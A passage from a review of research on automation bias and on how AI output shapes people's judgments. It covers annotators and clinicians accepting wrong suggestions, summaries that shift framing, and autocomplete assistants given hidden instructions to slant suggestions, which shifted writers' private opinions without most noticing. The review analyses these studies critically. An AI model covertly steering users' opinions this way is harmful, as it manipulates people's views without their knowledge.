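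Beck and colleagues varied three things at random. Some workers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. The first three suggestions were all wrong for some workers and all right for the others. Half could win a bonus of £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, where four of the suggestions were wrong.

Having to supply a correction made people accept more wrong suggestions, as the effort account predicts, but also reject fewer right ones. Accuracy was slightly higher with this requirement, at 68% against 66%, though the difference disappeared in a model that controlled for other factors. The paper's abstract gives an incomplete picture by presenting the correction rule as a source of dangerous shortcuts. Someone who suspects an error but cannot find a better number in the table has a decent reason to reconsider,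 and many suspicions in this experiment were unfounded.

Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions had a clear effect. The workers' errors were more closely related to their attitudes. Among the 1,230 who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who viewed AI and automation favourably accepted more wrong suggestions, and the sceptics rejected more correct ones. Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference.

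People caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong cell, but 31% of errors that could be spotted only by applying the definitions in the instructions.

That 31% may reflect confusion about the definitions rather than extreme deference. Workers who misunderstood the definitions would have made the same mistake alone, and the experiment had no group without suggestions for comparison. Results from one other table also suggest that workers didn't understand the rules. Its suggestion was right but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with two ways of accounting for electricity. Only 21% of answers to it were correct, so most workers rejected good advice.

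An earlier annotation study, *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), did include an unaided group. Participants with expertise in the subject marked and labelled passages of text, some with a model's suggestions and some without. When the model had picked out the right passage but given it the wrong label, the median user accepted the label 17% of the time, with individual rates ranging from 8% to 58%.

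More worryingly, when the model suggested nothing for a passage, users who had seen its suggestions elsewhere marked a median of 58% of such passages, compared with 74% for users who worked without suggestions. These experts were fairly good at rejecting the model's mistakes but noticeably worse at finding what it had left out. This is a concern for summaries too, because the planner can check a sentence about shopkeepers against their letter, but nothing in the summary will prompt her to look for residents it doesn't mention.

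### How often the aid is wrong

Researchers plant many errors so that they have enough to analyze. The aid failed in 12 of Skitka's 100 events, and four of the seven tables that Beck and colleagues scored had wrong suggestions. An office would soon stop using an aid that was wrong this often, and the high error rate affects whether relying on suggestions or checking them looks sensible.

In a hypothetical example, a sceptical worker catches 80% of an aid's wrong suggestions but also rejects 30% of its right ones, while a trusting worker catches 60% and rejects 10%. If four of seven suggestions are wrong, the sceptic judges 76% of them correctly and the trusting worker 73%. If the aid is right 95% of the time and both workers keep their habits, the sceptic scores about 71% and the trusting worker about 89%.

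Beck and colleagues' finding that sceptics were more accurate cannot be generalised to a good aid. Their finding that sceptics caught more errors might generalise, and it would matter a great deal if one missed error does more harm than many needless checks.

The catch rates in these experiments may not apply to real work, because people adjust to how often they find errors. They probably check less carefully when they have found none for months than when they find one in every other case. If so, experiments with frequent errors understate the share of rare errors that people miss. On the other hand, people at work may know the cases better than participants do, and they have more time to check and more at stake.

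Experiments with planted errors can show that wrong output causes mistakes people would not otherwise make, provided there is an unaided group. They can also show which kinds of error people catch. They cannot show how often such mistakes occur in ordinary use, because that depends on how often the real aid errs and whether it errs on cases its users also find hard. The pathology study comes closer on that last point because the wrong advice came from its model's own errors.

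### Multitasking, difficulty, time pressure and experience

Reviews consistently find that wrong advice does harm in medicine. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which erroneous decision support raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgment by 26%. At that rate, clinicians who are wrong in 20% of cases without advice would be wrong in about 25% with wrong advice. The reviews' findings on what makes the harm larger are much less consistent.

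In their review, Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even without competing tasks, the traditional explanation for it. Skitka's experiment also gives reason to doubt that explanation. If students with the aid had neglected the gauges to concentrate on the joystick, they should have kept the symbol better aligned than students without it. They did not, and they found the work just as hard. They seem to have stopped watching the gauges without using the attention they saved for anything else.

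Difficulty also has mixed effects on whether people accept the AI's suggestions. Hard cases take more effort to verify, which should favour acceptance, and the errors that the emissions annotators missed most often were those that took some understanding to see. But Beck and colleagues cite work by Salimzadeh and colleagues in which complex or uncertain tasks led people to disagree with the AI more.

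The evidence on time pressure is similarly split. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced reliance. In their own experiment, the experts judged half the images against a ten-second countdown. Crossings to the wrong side of the threshold were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 out of 280 in each condition. In those cases, the final estimates were off by about 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it. The experts also moved slightly further towards the AI overall under the countdown, scoring 0.54 rather than 0.48 on a scale where 1 means full adoption. With only 19 crossings in each condition, the result on frequency is weak evidence. A countdown also does not closely resemble the pressure pathologists actually face, which comes from having many slides to review.

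Experience usually reduces reliance on an aid, but it does not fully protect people from wrong advice. On the same scale, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, for a predicted gap of 0.18 between experts with less than five years and those with more than fifteen. Dreiseitl and Binder found in 2005 that less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis when a decision aid contradicted it. But when Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists wrong AI recommendations on mammograms, accuracy fell at every level of experience. In one study by Mosier and colleagues, the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

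### Are experts different?

Many of these participants were students or online workers, who may follow an aid because they know little about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examined 37 evaluations of AI systems that help people analyse data and found that automation bias was weaker or absent where experts did realistic tasks. If that holds generally, much of the laboratory evidence overstates the problem.

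The count behind this claim is inconsistent. It covers nine studies but sorts them into groups of five, two and three, which add up to ten. Realistic studies are also scarce. Of the 24 tasks that Ziadeh and Knoche list for systems without a chat interface, only nine had the intended users doing a job in context. They also acknowledge that studies disagreed about whether domain experts showed automation bias, even with systems that suggest a single answer for approval.

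Still, the objection has some merit. An online worker who doesn't understand an accounting rule has no correct judgment to give up, and without an unaided group, researchers will count his ignorance as deference. Experts have more correct judgments to give up, but they also have the knowledge to recognise bad advice. The pathologists' assessments mostly stayed on the same side of the threshold whatever the AI suggested, and the expert annotators rejected most of the wrong labels.

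The pilots are a counterexample, because almost all of them shut down a healthy engine even though they were professionals in a realistic simulation and knew which indicators to consult. One possible reason is that the pathologists had already judged every image alone, whereas the pilots had formed no opinion before the alarm. Another is that an engine fire seems to demand a fast response, and leaving a burning engine running is a far worse mistake than shutting down a healthy one. Nobody has separated these explanations. Knowing the subject also did not stop the expert annotators from marking fewer of the passages that the model had passed over, which is a second reason for caution. Expertise seems to protect people better against wrong statements than against omissions.

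### When people distrust algorithms

Other research suggests that people use machine advice too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust an algorithm's decisions and prefer a human's. In its best-known form, shown in experiments that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, people turned against an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperformed humans overall. The opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, is giving an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person.

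People tend to give algorithmic advice more weight than advice in general. Rosbach and colleagues cite a mean weight of advice of about 0.45 for algorithmic advice in work by Logg and colleagues, and about 0.54 for general practitioners who received an AI's assessment of cancer risk. The usual figure for advice in general is around 0.3. None of these values is excessive in itself. Moving halfway towards the advice is roughly the best policy when the adviser is independent and about as accurate as the person advised, and the person should move further when the adviser is better.

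A person can rely on an aid too little on average and still follow it when it is wrong, so aversion is not evidence against automation bias. The planner described earlier guessed that 40% of the letters supported the closure, when the true figure was 42%. If she discounts the aid's figure of 60% heavily and moves only three tenths of the way toward it, she ends at 46%, and her error doubles from two points to four. Skitka's students rated their aid as less reliable than it was and still followed most of its wrong instructions. The pathologists resisted most contrary advice, including advice that would have corrected them, but accepted more bad corrections than good ones.

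The order in which people see an aid's successes and failures should also affect how much they rely on it. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which seeing a system's strengths before its weaknesses increased both reliance and errors. Beck and colleagues' own participants behaved no differently after three wrong suggestions than after three right ones, which fits neither that result nor Dietvorst's. But people can turn against an algorithm for its errors only if they notice them, and an annotator who approved the first three wrong figures would have believed the AI had been right each time.

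### After the aid is gone

There is little direct evidence on whether people keep making an aid's errors after it is removed. In the experiment that Di Santi and Florida cite, people went on reproducing an AI's bias without its help, which suggests that some of the effect lasts. Beck and colleagues cite related work by Glickman and Sharot, who found that interacting with a biased AI can amplify people's own biases, and by Wu and colleagues, who found that people who went back to working alone after using AI were less motivated and more bored.

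Di Santi and Florida propose tracking the problem with regular tests taken without the AI. Their measure, the human cognitive drift rate, is the change in unaided performance divided by the time between two tests. If the planner checks building applications alone and scores 80% in January and 74% in July, her drift rate is minus one percentage point a month. They have tried the measure only in a computer simulation, with no human participants.

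If a reviewer's average score falls, she may have adopted the decision aid's errors, or she may just be out of practice. The average doesn't distinguish between the two, but the kinds of errors she makes can. If she is out of practice, her new errors should be scattered across all sorts of applications. If the aid tends to miss narrow fire exits and she now misses them too, while doing as well as ever on everything else, she has probably learned that mistake from the aid.

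To test whether people learn an aid's mistakes and repeat them without it, researchers would have to plant errors that all skew in the same direction, then remove the aid and compare participants' answers on new cases with those of a group that never had it. Researchers deliberately varied the errors in the cockpit and emissions experiments, so participants had no consistent mistake to learn.

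## Experiments on reading machine-written summaries

In the cockpit and emissions experiments, the aids made mistakes that a researcher could count, but a summary can mislead without containing a false sentence. It may leave out the forty residents who need a car at the door. It may change the tone, saying that a resident "accepts" the closure when she wrote that she "supposes" she could live with it. People who write to a council often open with something polite about quieter streets before they complain, so a summary that draws mostly on the openings of their letters makes them sound happier than they are.

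### How often summaries change the tone

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, measured changes in tone and emphasis. They had four language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers counted a difference between the two labels as a framing change, and found one in 21.86% of summaries on average.

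Rates for individual models ranged from 14.5% to 34.5%, and most of the changes were to or from neutral. Complete reversals between positive and negative occurred in at most 4% of any model's review summaries and under 1% of its interview summaries. The most common change in the reviews was from positive to neutral.

Some of these changes may be labelling errors by the model. In one review, a customer calls a tablet fun and useful, then complains about its storage and battery, and finally returns it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. But the summary mentions the features the customer liked, the complaints and the return, and many people would call it fair.

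Alessa and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on 500 reviews and found that its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabels 8% of texts, and its errors on reviews and summaries are independent, the labels for a review and its summary will differ in about 15% of cases even when every summary is faithful. Three of the four models had framing-change rates between 14.5% and 16% on the reviews. The errors are probably related, since a review that is hard to label tends to have a summary that is hard to label, so labeling errors should produce differences in fewer than 15% of cases. Still, the real share of framing changes could be well below one in five.

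The researchers later revised the audit under the title *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. In their replies to peer reviewers, they added two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, which changed the framing of about 27% of reviews and 44% of interviews. This raised the overall average from 21.86% to 26.4%. All six models are small or old, so these rates may not apply to the systems that search engines and shops now use. The replies also describe the Amazon sample as the 1,000 longest reviews, while the first version calls it random. Long reviews tend to mix praise with complaint, which makes a single label less meaningful.

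Alessa and colleagues measured emphasis by dividing each source into thirds and calculating how similar the summary was to each third, using numerical representations of the texts' meaning. They counted a summary as biased towards the start if its similarity score was more than 0.05 higher for the first third than for the middle third. This happened in 5.94% of cases, or 10.12% in the version published in December 2025, which includes the two newer models in the average.

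A summary that favours the start of a text can still be a good one. The researchers argued that all parts of an interview are equally valid, but the editor handling the paper replied that there would then be no point in summarising it. One reviewer complained that the researchers had not compared the models with human summarisers. They answered that humans cannot summarise at this scale, so the practical question is whether the machines' error rates are acceptable. That is a fair answer for a company deciding whether to use a summariser, but it leaves open whether machine summaries distort more than human ones.

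Telling a model to avoid bias did not reliably help. One prompt told it to be an unbiased summariser, keep the original sentiment and cover every part of the text. With this prompt, one Llama model changed the framing of 15.2% of reviews, compared with 14.5% without it, and its rate of bias towards the start of the text rose from 7.0% to 22.9%.

### Buying from a summary that is too positive

The audit's revised version includes an experiment on whether such changes affect people's choices. Participants read either an original product review, which was neutral or negative, or a model's summary that wrongly made it positive, and then decided whether to buy the product. About 84% chose the product after the summary and about 52% after the original review. Those who read the summary were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

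According to the abstract of the published version, people were 32% more likely to buy after reading a model's summary. The difference is evidently 32 percentage points, since 84% is over 60% higher than 52%. More importantly, the result applies only to summaries that had become too positive, which are rare. In the first version, each of the four models turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary in about 4% of cases. If each of those summaries raised the chance of a purchase by 32 points and all others had no effect, purchases would rise by about 1.3 points overall. Summaries that make positive reviews sound neutral are more common and would presumably reduce sales.

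The experiment also does not show that people rely too much on summaries. Each buyer had either the summary or the review, so those with the misleading summary had no contrary evidence to ignore and acted sensibly on what they read.

### One-sided summaries on a search page

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, put the contrary evidence on the same page as the summary. They showed each of 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed, in random order, four results describing benefits, four describing harms and four that were neutral.

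One group saw only these results. The others also saw a 100-word "AI Overview", either at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o wrote it from the same results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. For example, the benefit summary for raw milk covered digestion, allergies, immunity and nutrients but omitted E. coli and Salmonella, although one of the results on the page included a warning about both.

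Participants then rated the product or practice, how likely they were to use it, and a related policy, all on six-point scales. These are the differences from the group without a summary, with the effect size d (the difference divided by the standard deviation) in brackets:

| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38 (0.25) | −0.40 (−0.27) |
| Intention to use | +0.15 (0.09), not significant | −0.35 (−0.21) |
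| Policy view | +0.06 (0.04), not significant | −0.34 (−0.23) |

An effect size of 0.25 is small. If you picked at random one person who had read the benefit summary and one who had seen no summary, the first would have the more favourable attitude about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect. But readers of benefit summaries and readers of harm summaries ended up 0.77 points apart, about half a standard deviation, after seeing the same twelve results. At least one group must have given its summary too much weight.

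Xu and colleagues conclude that summaries shifted attitudes, intentions and policy views. But their main test was for a joint effect of the benefit and harm summaries, so a strong effect of the harm summaries is enough to make the result significant. Benefit summaries alone did not significantly change intentions or policy views. However, the effects of the two kinds of summary did not differ significantly in size, so the results don't show that only harm summaries work either.

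The paper's description of the policy scale also conflicts with its interpretation of the results. It describes the scale as support for restrictions, such as limits on selling raw milk, but people who had read about harms scored lower on it. Taken literally, reading about a product's dangers made them less keen to restrict it. Xu and colleagues treat the lower scores as agreement with the summary, so they presumably reversed the scale before analysing it.

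The summary affected attitudes more when it was at the top than in the middle, but its placement made no significant difference to intentions or policy views. Attitudes after benefit and harm summaries differed by 0.97 points when the summary was at the top and by 0.57 points when it was in the middle. Anchoring on the first item therefore cannot easily explain the whole effect, although readers may notice a block of text with its own heading first, wherever it is.

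Another possible explanation is repetition. A reader of the benefit summary saw the case for raw milk twice and the case against it once. Xu and colleagues argue that extra exposure does not explain their results, because reading times did not differ significantly between the five groups. But taken together, the four groups with a summary spent an average of 98.9 seconds on the page, against 86.4 seconds for the group without one. That gap is more than two and a half times its standard error, so people probably did spend longer on the page when it included a summary.

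The experiment also had no summary by a human author. The same hundred words under a journalist's name might have moved readers just as far, which would mean the effect came from one-sided writing and had little to do with machines. There is some evidence that the AI label mattered, because people who trusted AI more tended to shift further on several measures. However, they rated their trust after reading the page, so a convincing summary could have raised it.

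About a fifth of participants misreported whether their page had contained an AI summary. Excluding them did not change the main results, but analysing them separately would be more informative. If people who had seen a summary but did not remember it changed their views as much as those who remembered it, they would have adopted a view without recognising where it came from.

### Summaries and reviews in either order

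In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 participants to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product, participants read Amazon's description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of those reviews, and then whichever they had not yet seen. After each step, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales.

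The researchers took real summaries from Amazon and edited them to be clearly positive or clearly negative about the same features. The four reviews were either all favourable or all unfavourable, and they agreed with the summary for some products and conflicted with it for others.

Wang and colleagues measured each source's effect as "directional influence", the change in a rating multiplied by +1 if the source is positive and −1 if it is negative. Suppose someone rates the camera 4 after reading the description and 2 after reading a negative summary. The change is −2, so the summary's directional influence is +2. If positive reviews then bring her rating back to 4, their directional influence is also +2. If the negative summary had instead raised her rating from 4 to 5, its directional influence would have been −1.

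Summaries moved attitudes by an average of 0.64 points in the direction the summary favored. The order of the summary and the reviews made a large difference. In one of the researchers' models, a summary moved attitudes by about 0.89 points when it came before the reviews and by about 0.39 when it came after them. The reviews had much the same influence in either position.

Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones, especially when they came first. For summaries in first position, the same model implies a shift of about 1.5 points towards a negative summary and 0.3 towards a positive one. Part of this gap could come from the rating scale, since someone who rates a camera 4 after reading the seller's description can go up by only one point but down by three. The model adjusts for the earlier rating, but in the same way for positive and negative summaries, so it cannot correct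 for this.

When the reviews and the summary conflicted, the reviews had more influence on attitudes. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." Disagreement increased the reviews' influence by 0.67 points and the summary's by only about 0.08.

People who side with the four reviews may be relying on the summary too little, since four reviews are a tiny sample and a faithful summary of several hundred should usually count for more. But not every summary is faithful. Wang and colleagues cite work by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries made polarised comment threads look balanced. Wang and colleagues' own experiment had no correct rating, because they had chosen the reviews and edited the summaries to fit each condition.

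Wang and colleagues interpret the effect of order as anchoring, but their results only partly fit this. If people anchored on whichever source they read first, reviews should also have had less influence when they came second, and they did not. Another explanation is that a general summary adds little for someone who has already read four detailed reviews, while the reviews can still add a lot for someone who has read only the summary. A test for anchoring would compare the final ratings of people who read the same summary and reviews in opposite orders, but the researchers compared how much people's ratings changed at each step.

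Under either explanation, reviews can correct a bad first impression from a summary only for people who go on to read them. Everyone in this experiment had to read both the summary and the reviews, but Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on links.

### Influence that readers do not recognise

After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been, usually putting the reviews first. Wang and colleagues then compared these rankings with how much each source had changed participants' ratings.

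In about two thirds of cases, participants correctly ranked the more influential source higher. In 27.8% of cases for purchase intentions and 28.3% for attitudes, they ranked the reviews higher although the summary had influenced them more. The opposite mistake occurred in about 5% of cases. Wang and colleagues describe the first mistake as unrecognised reliance on the summaries. They had not planned the analysis in advance and call it exploratory.

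This experiment comes closer to measuring the fourth level of adoption than most do, because it compares what people report with the measured shift in their own ratings. But the question was about helpfulness, and a source can be more helpful without being more influential. Suppose someone reads a negative summary of the camera and drops her rating from 4 to 2. She then reads four negative reviews, one of them about a shutter that jammed during a paid photoshoot, and stays at 2. The summary accounts for all the measured change, but she may still correctly rank the reviews as more helpful because they gave her a reason to believe the summary.

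Cases like hers should be common, since over half of attitude ratings did not change after a summary that agreed with the reviews, and 43% did not change after reviews that agreed with the summary. The ranking also forced people to put one source above another, even if they thought both equally useful. (The percentages themselves do not quite fit together. Participants ranked the summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, which together with the other figures implies that the summary was more influential in about 39% of cases. The paper gives 27% to 28%, so ties may have been counted differently.)

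A better test would be to ask people who read a summary what ratings they would have given without it, and compare their guesses with the ratings of people who never saw one.

### Summaries of historical events

Xu and colleagues told a model to be one-sided, and Wang and colleagues edited their summaries by hand. Sociologists at Yale and Rutgers tested whether a model's ordinary summaries also shift opinions (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026, *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*). They chose two events that most people know little about: the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests by the Third World Liberation Front, which demanded better representation of ethnic minorities in universities.

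According to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), 1,912 participants read either GPT-4o's default summaries of the events or the corresponding Wikipedia entries. Others read summaries that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write with a liberal or conservative slant. Participants who read the default or liberal summaries expressed more liberal opinions about the events than those who read the Wikipedia entries. The conservative summaries moved opinions the other way, but the effect was statistically significant only among readers who already considered themselves conservative.

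The default summaries had a small effect, which Karell describes as a shift from leaning moderate to leaning somewhat liberal. It is still important evidence because nobody had asked for a slant and, according to Karell, such summaries can shift opinions even when their information is accurate.

The researchers attribute the shift to biases that the model acquired in training. But the comparison shows only that people who read GPT-4o's account ended up with more liberal views than people who read Wikipedia's. A neutral account could lie between the two, or Wikipedia's could be the slanted one. To find out, researchers would need historians to check both texts against the historical record without knowing the source of either. Each participant also had only one text, so the shift is evidence of what the summary conveyed, not of a failure to check it.

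People may also remember a summary better than the material behind it. Xu and colleagues cite 1980 work by Reder and Anderson, who found that readers of summaries recalled information better than readers of the full texts. *Generating the Past* (2025) reports two experiments on how AI chatbots' summaries of historical events affect what people know. Better recall is usually useful, but people may remember a summary's slant as well as its facts. A planner who remembers a one-page summary clearly and the 300 letters behind it only vaguely will rely on the summary when she later has to explain the residents' views, even if she read every letter.

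### When moving towards a summary is learning

Someone who knows nothing about the Seattle strike should change her opinion after reading a summary of it. How much she should change it depends on how the summary was produced, which she usually cannot see.

Suppose the planner initially thinks the letters are equally likely to be mostly for or mostly against the closure, and the summary reports majority support. If the software identifies the majority correctly 85% of the time, whichever side it is on, she should now be 85% confident that most of the letters support the closure. If someone has set the software to emphasise support whatever the letters contain, its report carries no information about the majority, and she should stay at 50%. The summary looks the same in both cases, so she cannot tell from it alone whether moving to 85% would be ordinary learning or a mistake.

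The readers of Xu and colleagues' mock pages were in the second situation without knowing it. People expect a search engine to summarise what it finds, so a reader could reasonably have assumed that the overview fairly reflected the twelve results and concluded that they leaned heavily to one side. But the results were directly above or below the overview, and a minute's reading would have shown that they were evenly split. In Jovchevski and colleagues' terms, readers who skipped the results showed the weak form of automation bias, while those who read them and still sided with the overview showed the strong form. Xu and colleagues did not record which results people read, so their experiment cannot distinguish the two forms.

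The design also made checking harder than it would be on a real page. Participants could not click on any result, and the web addresses were fictitious, so they could not favour a health agency's site over a farm shop's. Someone thinking of giving raw milk to a child would probably look further than a participant paid a dollar to browse a page. But Xu and colleagues point out that many people come across such summaries without much interest in the topic, and the mock page resembles that situation fairly well.

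Xu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both asked for ratings right after the reading. The median participant finished the search-page study in four minutes and 34 seconds. Participants answered privately, but a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation could disappear by the next day.

Karell suggests that small effects could compound in people who often use chatbots to look up facts. For that to happen, each shift in opinion would have to last until the next, and the summaries would have to lean the same way. Researchers could test this by giving one group several summaries with the same slant over a few weeks, giving another group balanced ones, and comparing their opinions a month later.

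## Experiments on writing with machine suggestions

People can silently disagree with a one-sided summary they read, but when they write with machine suggestions, any they accept appear under their own names. If the planner types "The residents' main concern is" and accepts her word processor's suggestion of "access for deliveries", she has stated an opinion that she may not have held a second earlier. Self-perception theory predicts that she may later take it for her own view. She may also support the claim with examples from the letters, which she would have had no reason to do if she had only read it.

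### Suggestions for and against social media

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large test of whether such suggestions change opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences in reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote unaided. The others had an assistant based on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that suggested a continuation about 1.5 seconds after they stopped typing. They could accept it word by word, ask for another or keep typing. Hidden instructions made the suggestions favour social media for 508 people and criticise it for 491.

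The researchers measured expressed and private opinions separately. They had 500 other people judge the opinions expressed in the posts, sentence by sentence. They later surveyed the writers about their private opinions, including whether social media is good for society.

Writers with the positive assistant were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures must be ratios of odds, not of percentages. In the control group, 38% of sentences were critical. The posts' average score, which counts a favourable sentence as +1 and a critical one as −1, fell by 0.29 points with the critical assistant. It would have fallen by much more if the share of critical sentences had doubled to 76%. Doubling the odds gives a share of about 55%. By the same calculation, the share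 of favourable sentences rose from 28% to about 44% with the positive assistant.

Measured in standard deviations, people's private opinions moved less than half as far as their posts. The effect size for opinions was 0.22 with the positive assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, compared with about 0.5 for the posts. In the survey, 45% of people who had used the positive assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Still, the two groups' opinions shifted in opposite directions, so at least one group gave the suggestions too much weight, as with the one-sided search summaries.

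Jakesch and colleagues call this kind of influence "latent persuasion", in which a language model shifts its users' views by producing some opinions more often than others, making those opinions easier to express. Unlike ordinary persuasion, it doesn't require someone to compose a message for an audience, because a model can favor some opinions by accident. It is also hard to detect from outside, since each user sees different sentences.

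### People who accepted little

The keystroke logs suggest that the result is only partly due to paid participants pressing the tab key just to finish sooner. People wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. About one in four accepted nothing at all, while one in ten took over three quarters of their post from the assistant.

Posts by people who finished in under 160 seconds differed from the control group's by 0.38 points on the same scale, compared with 0.20 for people who took four to six minutes. Writing quickly seems to have increased the effect, but people chose their own pace, and the slower writers may have had firmer opinions.

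The suggestions may also have influenced the sentences people wrote themselves. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 1,291 of the sessions and sorted the text into 20 topics, such as loneliness and global connections. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that a person wrote about it by 3.97, and still by 1.65 when the researchers left out text accepted from suggestions.

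Part of that second figure probably reflects writers' influence on the suggestions. The assistant continues what a person has already written, so someone who starts a sentence about addiction will see more suggestions about addiction. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is not strictly causal. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without one, although this comparison counts the suggested text they accepted.

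Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people who had just done the same task, showing them a replay of their own session. Many said that suggestions had appeared before they had finished thinking. One said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The researchers call this reactive writing, in which writers ask themselves whether they agree with the words on the screen rather than what they think.

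Writers can accept a suggestion because it is true and still be drawn away from what they meant to write. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Others added examples from their own lives to the assistant's points, or rejected a suggestion and then wrote a rebuttal, which kept them on its topic. The planner could go wrong in the same way without accepting anything false. She might accept a suggestion about deliveries, which are a real concern, write a paragraph about vans and never mention the residents who need a car at the door.

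People took about 31% of their text from the assistant on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for nearly two minutes of a four-minute task. The effort account of automation bias could still hold, because several interviewees found judging a sentence easier than composing one, even if it took as long.

### Five more topics and a failed warning

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues repeated the test on other issues. Their two preregistered experiments had 2,582 participants.

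*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two designs. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided, another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing, and a third had no autocomplete but read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then gave their opinion in a survey that also asked about unrelated topics.

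People who wrote with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than the control group. An equal shift would occur if nearly half of them moved one step, such as from "not sure" to mild support. The fixed list had a weaker effect.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions, now from GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and saw a continuation arguing that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards the side the suggestions leaned towards,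 whereas the control group did not shift.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues take the weaker effect of the fixed list as evidence that autocomplete works partly by getting people to put biased views into their own writing. That is plausible, but the two groups differed in other ways. Autocomplete users saw the arguments throughout the task, when they were looking for something to write, while the other group saw them once, at the start, and may have skimmed them. A cleaner test would show both groups the same suggestions at the same moments, but let only one group insert them.

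About 30% of the autocomplete users in the first experiment accepted no suggested words, and their opinions shifted as well. They were not a random sample, but comparing them with the control group probably understates their shift. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less from it. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing probably began with a lower opinion of testing than the control group. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that mere exposure to the suggestions may be enough to shift opinions. But people who reject every suggestion can still write about the topic in their own words, so the finding does not separate the effect of reading the suggestions from the effect of writing about the topic.

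The researchers expected a warning to help, as similar warnings have against misinformation. In the second experiment, they told some participants about the assistant's bias before the writing task and others immediately afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

Reactive writing may explain why neither the warning nor the explanation afterwards had a detectable effect. A warning gives people reason to distrust the assistant, but someone who accepts a sentence because she agrees with it is not relying on trust. By the time she reads an explanation afterwards, she has already made the argument, and learning that its source was biased does not show her what is wrong with it. However, the experiment divided 1,097 people among at least four conditions, so it could have missed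 a modest reduction in the assistant's influence.

### How many people noticed

Few people recognised that the suggestions were one-sided. According to Science News, roughly three quarters of the people who used the assistant in the 2026 experiments called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". In the social media experiment, 10% of people who agreed with the view the suggestions favoured rejected that description, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

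Most people also denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the social media experiment, about 34% of those who shared its view said that it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument, compared with about 20% of those who did not share it. Most of these denials could be right, because the share of people who called social media good differed by ten percentage points between the groups, which would require only one person in ten to have changed their answer. The half-point shift in the later study is harder to reconcile with widespread denial. If most of the people who moved went one step, nearly half of all participants moved, and some of those who denied any influence must have been wrong.

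One result from Jakesch and colleagues bears directly on the fourth level of adoption, although they treat it as a technical problem. At the end of the study, they asked people what they had thought of social media before taking part. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions alike on average, but the assistant shifted these recollections by 14% of a standard deviation, more than half the size of the shift in current opinions. Some people apparently remembered a view they had just acquired as one they had held all along. With about 500 people in each group, the difference is only about twice its standard error, so it needs replicating.

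### Drafts without a planted slant

Both co-writing studies used assistants that were deliberately given a strong slant. Jakesch and colleagues first put a hidden instruction before each person's text. When people argued firmly for the other side, GPT-3 tended to continue in their direction, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the latest sentence. In the end, 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported the intended side. An assistant without a deliberate slant might mostly suggest opinions the writer already holds.

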